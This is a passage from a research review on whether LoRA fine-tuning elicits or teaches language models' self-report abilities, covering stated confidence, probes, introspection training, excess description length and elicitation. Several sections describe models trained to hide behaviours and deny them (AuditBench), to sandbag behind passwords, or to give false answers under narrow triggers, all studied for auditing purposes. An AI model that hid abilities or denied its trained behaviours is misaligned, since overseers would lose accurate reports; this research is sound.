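The model stated 95% for 77.7% of its right answers and 5% for 77.1% of its wrong ones. Because it used only two confidence levels, the AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.774. The stated confidence separates right from wrong answers fairly well, but it can't distinguish a likely answer from a near certainty. The stated confidences are also too extreme, since answers given 95% were right 77% of the time and those given 5% were right 22%.

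As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers with the confidence targets shuffled. Its AUC was 0.501, so neither LoRA training in general nor practice with the format explains the improvement. But the control doesn't show whether the model trained on the real targets learned to report what it encodes or learned that certain kinds of question are hard, because the shuffled copy could learn neither. A classifier trained on the questions alone would help to separate these explanations.

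Probes on the original model had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token, and the main one reached 0.805. The trained report came close to 0.805, but the two scores are for different answers, because training also changed Gemma's answers and lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in the filtered version, so learning wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. Blandfort and Pawar's self-prediction training had a similar side effect.

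On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions not used in the training, accuracy rose from 54% to 77% and the AUC of stated confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Training on 2,000 trivia questions probably didn't add that much knowledge. The trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which may have helped it choose among the options. The shuffled copy's results can't confirm or rule this out, since only 66 of its 498 replies contained a readable answer.

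### Training on the probe's output

The following month, Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, used a probe to set the targets instead of repeated answers. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether the model's answer is right.
2. Use the probe's score for each answer as the confidence the model should state.
3. Train the model with LoRA to state that number.

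In the example about Charles Babbage's birthplace, the model would be trained with the adapter to write the probe's 35% instead of 80%. These targets cover the whole range from low to high confidence, whereas the success rates for Gemma were mostly 0% or 100%.

The study covers eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. Probes had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.88 for every model except Qwen 72B. The adapters changed the attention keys, the attention output matrix and the three matrices of each feed-forward network. They did not change the queries, the values or the unembedding matrix, which converts the final hidden state into token scores. Any improvement must therefore come from changes in the hidden states.

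For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained reports recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Over six training runs per model, the average AUC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B. The improvement carried over to two sets of factual questions outside the training data, with AUCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

A figure above 100% means that the model's report predicted correctness better than the probe that supplied its targets. This is possible because a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, while an adapter changes the computation that produces later states. Training the adapter may therefore give the model a better way to predict correctness, without some of the probe's mistakes.

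The method worked less well at 70 billion parameters. Training in two stages closed 66% of the gap and gave an AUC of 0.797, but this score comes from the model's probabilities for the different confidence tokens, not from the number it wrote, so someone who sees only the text would not get the full benefit. The token probabilities also did better in other models where the written numbers failed, so part of what training adds can be lost when the model picks a single number.

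To find out how the adapter works, Cacioli swapped hidden states between runs, using the same activation patching method as Kumaran and colleagues. Patching at the token where the model states its confidence changed the report in both directions, with success rates of 91% and 89%, and left 83% of the answers unchanged. This effect grew steadily with depth. Patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* interprets these results as a routing problem, in which the model has information about correctness that doesn't reach its report until training repairs the connection.

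The patching results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. As with Ding and Zhang's last-layer replacements, swapping the state that produces the next token should change the report no matter where the information came from, with a larger effect in later layers. An adapter that had taught the model a new way to estimate correctness could produce the same pattern. Cacioli acknowledges that the experiments don't trace the effect to specific components.

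Researchers also need to use the same readout before and after training. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trains models to predict their own accuracy, and the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rises from 0.04, for confidence the models stated in words, to 0.73, for a linear probe trained along with the model. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models became better at stating their confidence. The paper notes the change in readout and uses this step only to build models for further study.

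### Training on decisions and testing on reports

A model trained to state percentages may learn only which number to write in which situation. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training models on one kind of response and testing them on another.

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B states its confidence in an answer. In the other, the Delegate Game, it decides whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty separately, using the probabilities it gave to the answer options when it only had to answer. Its stated confidence followed this uncertainty better than chance before any task-specific training, and instruction tuning and LoRA strengthened the relationship.

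LoRA training on the Delegate Game alone also improved stated confidence. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", so the model could not have learned from them when to write 60% and when to write 90%. The improvement suggests that the decision to delegate and the stated confidence draw on some of the same information. It also fits Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer.

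The shared information might still be a general sense of which questions look difficult. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the Delegate Game as a way to discourage models from relying on such surface cues. After the researchers controlled for these cues, the models' decisions in the game were usually more closely related to their uncertainty than their stated confidence was. The game therefore seems a better source of training labels than ordinary confidence ratings, though it can't rule out every cue in the text.

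The ICML paper compares the model's stated confidence with its own uncertainty, not with whether its answer is correct. If a model gives 99% probability to a wrong option, reporting 99% confidence counts as a success. Anyone with access to the token scores can calculate this uncertainty without a probe, so the training mainly makes the model's stated confidence match its token scores.

The researchers also found that after training, the hidden states from which the model reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty. This is partly true by definition, because a report can only reflect uncertainty that is encoded in the hidden state that produces it. Their intervention is more informative because it shows that the model can adjust its report without changing its answers. When they changed the relevant directions in the hidden states, the confidence reports changed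 but the accuracy of the answers stayed mostly the same.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, pursued a similar aim with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to a model and moves it towards those that score well. They used one prompt to test whether the model knew an answer and another to ask whether it knew, and rewarded agreement between the two. They report that the improvement carried over to a range of settings not used in training.

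### Training on altered activations

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to report changes to its own activations, as Ferrara showed with a copy of Qwen. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* on small models that could not reliably report such changes beforehand.

They first checked whether injections make a model say yes regardless of the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, an injection raised the score for "Yes" relative to "No" almost equally for a question about an injected thought and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two increases correlated at 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength.

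Hahami and colleagues therefore trained the models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept, a task similar to Rubin and colleagues'. The training loss was

loss = −log p(number of the altered sentence)

The table gives average accuracy over many layers and injection strengths. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
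| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model improved most, but the larger models were already more capable than their average scores suggest. At the best layer and strength, they scored between 65% and 100% before training, depending on the test. Training mostly helped them succeed at less favourable layers and strengths.

The 1B model's accuracy depended heavily on how it was trained. It reached 60.6% when training injected concepts at a random layer each time, compared with 28.2% when the layer was always the same. Training with random noise instead of concepts gave only 14.9%. The training concepts came from the same set of 1,000 that the researchers had used to test the original models, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

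They also tested a task that was not in the training, in which the model had to pick which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, where guessing would score 50%. They describe this as generalisation, but the original model must have tended to choose the weaker injection, and training removed that tendency without making the model much better than chance on average. At the best settings, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so there was some transfer, although picking the best of many combinations favours a high score.

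Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate an altered sentence even in an untrained network, because the alteration leaves a trace. Fine-tuning may also just teach a model to use this trace. Hahami and colleagues' results show that small models can learn to report such changes, but they don't show that the models monitored their own states before fine-tuning.

### One adapter for many models

Each adapter described so far is specific to a single model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one LoRA that makes many models describe behaviour they have learned. It is intended for auditing, to help developers check whether fine-tuning has given a model an unwanted habit.

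They started from a base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy might play a car mechanic who hides safety problems, while another adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, A, on all the copies together. Its loss was

loss = −average of log p(correct description), with model = base + Δᵢ + A

where Δᵢ is the frozen change that gave copy i its behaviour. Since A is the same for every copy, it can't contain the answer for any one of them. It has to make each model produce a description that depends on Δᵢ. A final round of DPO taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible but false ones.

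The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained to deny them. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best method. The adapter also made 50 of the 56 models describe their behaviour correctly at least once. Shenoy and colleagues had not trained the adapter on these models or on models made in the same way.

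The adapter also often made models claim behaviours from its training that they did not have. In one test, two models had learned to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, they described something of this kind in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models without this habit. A single such claim would therefore only about double the odds that a model was underperforming on purpose.

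The adapter helped larger models more. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions on new copies from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion with the adapter, but stayed below 10% at every size without it. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 LoRA at a single layer performed 68.9% as well as the full adapter, which Shenoy and colleagues take as a sign that the models already had the information in an accessible form.

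The adapter was less successful with behaviour that a model had before the adapter's training began. In two such cases, the model described its behaviour correctly in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the same behaviour was added afterwards. The adapter may therefore learn partly to describe how a model differs from the original model, which would make it less useful for finding habits in the original.

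## Does fine-tuning reveal an existing capacity or teach a new one?

If a model guesses before fine-tuning and answers well afterwards, it may have had the ability all along or have just learned it, and the scores look the same either way. Researchers therefore look at how much training the improvement takes, because a model that already has an ability usually needs much less. Experiments in which researchers hid an ability on purpose support this idea. But a model can also learn a simple new skill with little training. The LoRA results on self-report pass only some of the checks that would help to tell the two explanations apart.

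### What it means to have an ability already

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, use a weaker criterion. They say a model has an ability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right output, which is close to saying that a probe succeeds.

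These definitions give different results for the models that Yuchi and colleagues asked to compare numbers in different notations. Probes were nearly always right before any fine-tuning, so under Jain and colleagues' definition the models already had nearly all of the ability. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, they had only as much of it as a good prompt could bring out.

Comparing two numbers and stating the result are also separate skills. A LoRA could teach a model to base its answer on a comparison it was already making before fine-tuning.

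### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training labels. Before the model trains on an example, it predicts the label. If it gives the correct label probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A correct label to which the model gave 50% costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave 93% costs about 0.1 bits. The model then trains on the example and predicts the next label. Excess description length (EDL) is

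EDL = Σ (−log₂ pᵢ) − n × L

where n is the number of training examples and L is the fully trained model's average cost per label on new examples. The sum is what the labels cost while the model was still learning, and n × L is what the same number of labels would cost the finished model. The difference estimates how much predictive information training put into the weights. Researchers can calculate it from the losses in the first pass through the data and a test set.

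EDL can separate two models with the same scores, as an invented example shows. Both models answer yes-or-no questions, start by guessing at 1 bit per label, and end at 0.1 bits. Model A already has the ability and needs 2 examples to identify the task. Model B lacks the ability and guesses through the first 60 examples. With 100 examples, encoding the labels takes 2 × 1 + 98 × 0.1 = 11.8 bits for A and 60 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 64 bits for B. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits from each gives an EDL of 1.8 bits for A and 54 bits for B.

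| Training examples | A: EDL (bits) | A: per example | B: EDL (bits) | B: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 54 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.018 | 54 | 0.54 |

Donoway and colleagues predict that when fine-tuning elicits an existing capacity, total EDL is small for the size of the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new capacity, they predict that total EDL is large, and that EDL per example may rise at first because the model has to see many parts of the task before it can handle new cases.

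Random labels give an EDL of about zero. A model can memorise them, but each new label still takes 1 bit to encode, so the EDL for 100 examples is 100 − 100 = 0.

A few bits can be enough for elicitation because training only has to identify which of the model's existing abilities the task requires. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If these three kinds of reply are equally likely, one example showing which kind is wanted provides log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, without teaching the model any arithmetic.

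*Bits That Count*, an experimental companion paper from 2026, reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example was sometimes enough. Donoway and colleagues describe one controlled test in which first teaching models to multiply in one notation cut the information they needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. The earlier teaching therefore changed the related task from a case of teaching to one of elicitation.

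EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training method, so only values from the same method are comparable. Learning the answer format can also distort it early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A more basic difficulty for self-report is that a low EDL fits the view that the ability was already there but doesn't prove it, because some new rules are also simple. A model could learn to state low confidence whenever a question concerns an obscure person, and this might take only a few bits even if the model had never assessed its own answers.

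### Training a handful of parameters

Another approach limits the number of weights that training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by the same group, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95%. Across model families, sizes and kinds of task, the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

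By this standard, an ordinary LoRA is large. The rank-16 adapter that Yuchi and colleagues trained for Llama-2-7B covers two matrices in each of 32 layers and has about 8.4 million parameters. Each of their 8,000 training labels identifies one of two numbers. For a model that starts by guessing, the labels carry about 8,000 bits in total, or less than 0.001 bits per parameter.

Donoway and colleagues found that small adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training elicits an existing capacity, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it teaches a new one. The number-comparison adapter was far below both limits, so it had plenty of room to learn something new, and its success is weak evidence of what the model could do before. Success with a few hundred parameters would be stronger evidence. In an extreme case, Villuri and colleagues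 fitted only one number, a threshold for Qwen3-0.6B.

### Whether the behaviour was already within reach

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it could produce in a realistic number of attempts before post-training. The paper classifies training as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

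Their argument borrows the idea of free energy from physics. Many training methods favour responses with a high reward but penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best compromise between the two is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the original probability of response y, R(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its starting point. Suppose that the right answer starts at 1% and earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises to 60%. An answer that started at one in a billion would rise only to about one in 7 million.

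A large gain in accuracy can come entirely from making existing behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that the model already produces reliably, rare ones that turn up in repeated samples, ones it can reach only through a series of unlikely steps, and ones it effectively can't produce. They argue that the same analysis covers supervised fine-tuning, with the example answers in place of the reward. Whether training created an ability therefore depends less on the method than on where the examples came from and whether the original model could have produced them.

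This suggests sampling the original model many times before training it, to see whether it already produces the right answer. But that test is too easy to pass for a yes-or-no self-report, because the model can always produce either word, even if it doesn't give the right one in the right cases. The test must instead measure whether any prompt or sampling method makes the answers track the truth over many items.

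Accessible support also sometimes conflicts with the evidence from probes. For some of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples, yet a probe ranked that answer first when they added it to the list of candidates. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it, so it can't settle whether the model already had these answers.

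### Small models with a known history

With ordinary models, nobody knows for certain which abilities existed before fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by training small models from scratch. In one experiment, they trained a model mostly to count the letter "a" in strings, then fine-tuned it to count "b" using strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a".

The fine-tuned model could get some strings right by counting "a"s and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did. It failed on strings where this shortcut didn't work, and a probe could still recover the number of "a"s from its hidden states. Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore its original ability to count "a"s. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

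A LoRA that improves self-report could be a wrapper of this kind. It might convert an estimate of how hard the question looks into a percentage, which would work as long as hard-looking questions are the ones the model gets wrong.

In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists, and then trained them to use twists again. A control model had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and for one of the six models that had unlearned twists.

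| Steps of retraining | Had unlearned twists | Had never seen them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models start with the same score and end with similar scores, so only how fast they learned shows which one had the ability before fine-tuning. Another model that started at 12% also learned faster than the control. The figures are rough, though. Almost every percentage in the full results is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories.

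### Abilities behind a password

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities in larger models by training them to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one unless the prompt included the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the password-locked models without the password.

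On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole response is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. If a model is guessing among four options, the correct letter gives it at most 2 bits of information, while a program gives it many tokens to learn from. A yes-or-no self-report gives at most 1 bit, so needing hundreds of examples doesn't by itself mean that a model is learning something new.

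Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. But the method needed good demonstrations. Training with a reward for correct answers instead recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was too weak to find correct solutions by chance. Training on the weak model's own answers raised accuracy slightly in two of the four tasks, so fine-tuning can recover a little of a hidden ability even when the examples don't show it.

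These models had learned the good behaviour well before the researchers locked it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by training very small models with the lock from the start. Those models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which is still a small amount.

A later study, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), tested both password-locked models and models whose abilities were hidden more thoroughly by circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal states behind an unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but adding vectors to the hidden states could not. On code, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The failure of every prompt to elicit an ability is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it.

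Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested self-reports against known truths by implanting seven hidden behaviours in models, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. They trained a LoRA to make each model describe its own behaviour, using that model and the data that had given it the behaviour. The LoRA detected all seven. The adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained to work on many models missed some of the behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. The new adapter roughly halved the rate of such false reports.

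The new adapter also succeeded when a model had become harmful more broadly than its training data would suggest, so it probably does more than summarise that data. These tests show whether the reports are true, but not whether the models could have produced them before the adapter's training, because the researchers hid the behaviour and not the ability to describe it.

### Five checks on a LoRA result

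Together, these experiments suggest five checks for a LoRA that improves self-report.

- Few examples. If a handful is enough, the model probably had most of what it needed. The number of bits is a better measure than the number of examples.
- Transfer to an untrained format or task. A wrapper around a surface cue should fail when the cue no longer fits.
- Failure with shuffled targets. If training on randomly reassigned labels works as well, the improvement came from the format or from training as such. This check can't separate elicitation from teaching, since a model that is learning something new also needs the right labels.
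- A probe that succeeded beforehand. Success shows that the information was available, though the probe may have learned to use surface cues or a trace that the model ignores.
- Unchanged behaviour. If training also changes the model's answers, the new reports describe a different model from the one the probe read.

The table applies them to three studies, of number comparison, stated confidence and injected emotional states.

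| Check | Yuchi and colleagues | Cacioli | Ferrara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Not tested (8,000 used) | Not tested (2,000 used) | Not tested (1,520 used) |
| Transfer | Not tested (one template) | Unclear | Mostly failed |
| Shuffled targets | Not run | Passed | Different control |
| Earlier probe | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Unchanged behaviour | Not tested | Failed | Not tested (fixed answers) |

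For the number comparisons, the best evidence of an existing ability is the probe together with the gains from worked examples in the prompt.

Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it gets a question right, and ran the most checks. A copy trained on shuffled targets reached about the same training loss as the copy trained on the real ones, so it memorised its targets equally well, but its stated confidence was uninformative on new questions. Donoway and colleagues' analysis of random labels predicts this result. Reports from the copy trained on real targets predicted correctness better than a measure based on the model's token scores (AUC 0.774 versus 0.701), so that copy did more than put the measure into words. It failed the last check because training lowered its accuracy, and it is unclear whether its reports transfer to a second benchmark because the format of its answers changed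 too.

Ferrara trained LoRAs on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to report injected states such as pain, sadness and fear. The text was identical in every condition, so a model could identify the right label only from its internal state, which makes this a stronger control than shuffling. On new tasks, the trained models named the state correctly every time. But when they were tested on states left out of training, they called many of them "nothing" and gave most of the rest the name of a similar state from training. The models seem to have learned a name for each trained pattern, since a general ability to describe internal states should have carried over better.

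Llama-3.1-8B showed better transfer: training it only on decisions in the Delegate Game also improved its stated confidence. This is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning reveals an existing capacity.

A model can also report a state correctly without drawing on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which calls this problem causal bypass, uses LoRA to train models to state how active a particular neuron is at a particular word. A model might estimate the number from the word alone, having learned which words usually activate that neuron. Researchers could detect this by changing the activation while keeping the text the same. Researchers also choose how to number the neurons, so a model has to learn at least the numbering from the training examples.

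The three studies in the table lack a control like Jain and colleagues' model that had never been trained on plot twists. For number comparison, researchers could give the same LoRA training to a finished model and to an earlier checkpoint that can follow the question but whose hidden states don't yet reveal which number is larger. If the finished model needed far fewer bits to reach the same accuracy, that would be good evidence that the training drew on an existing capacity.
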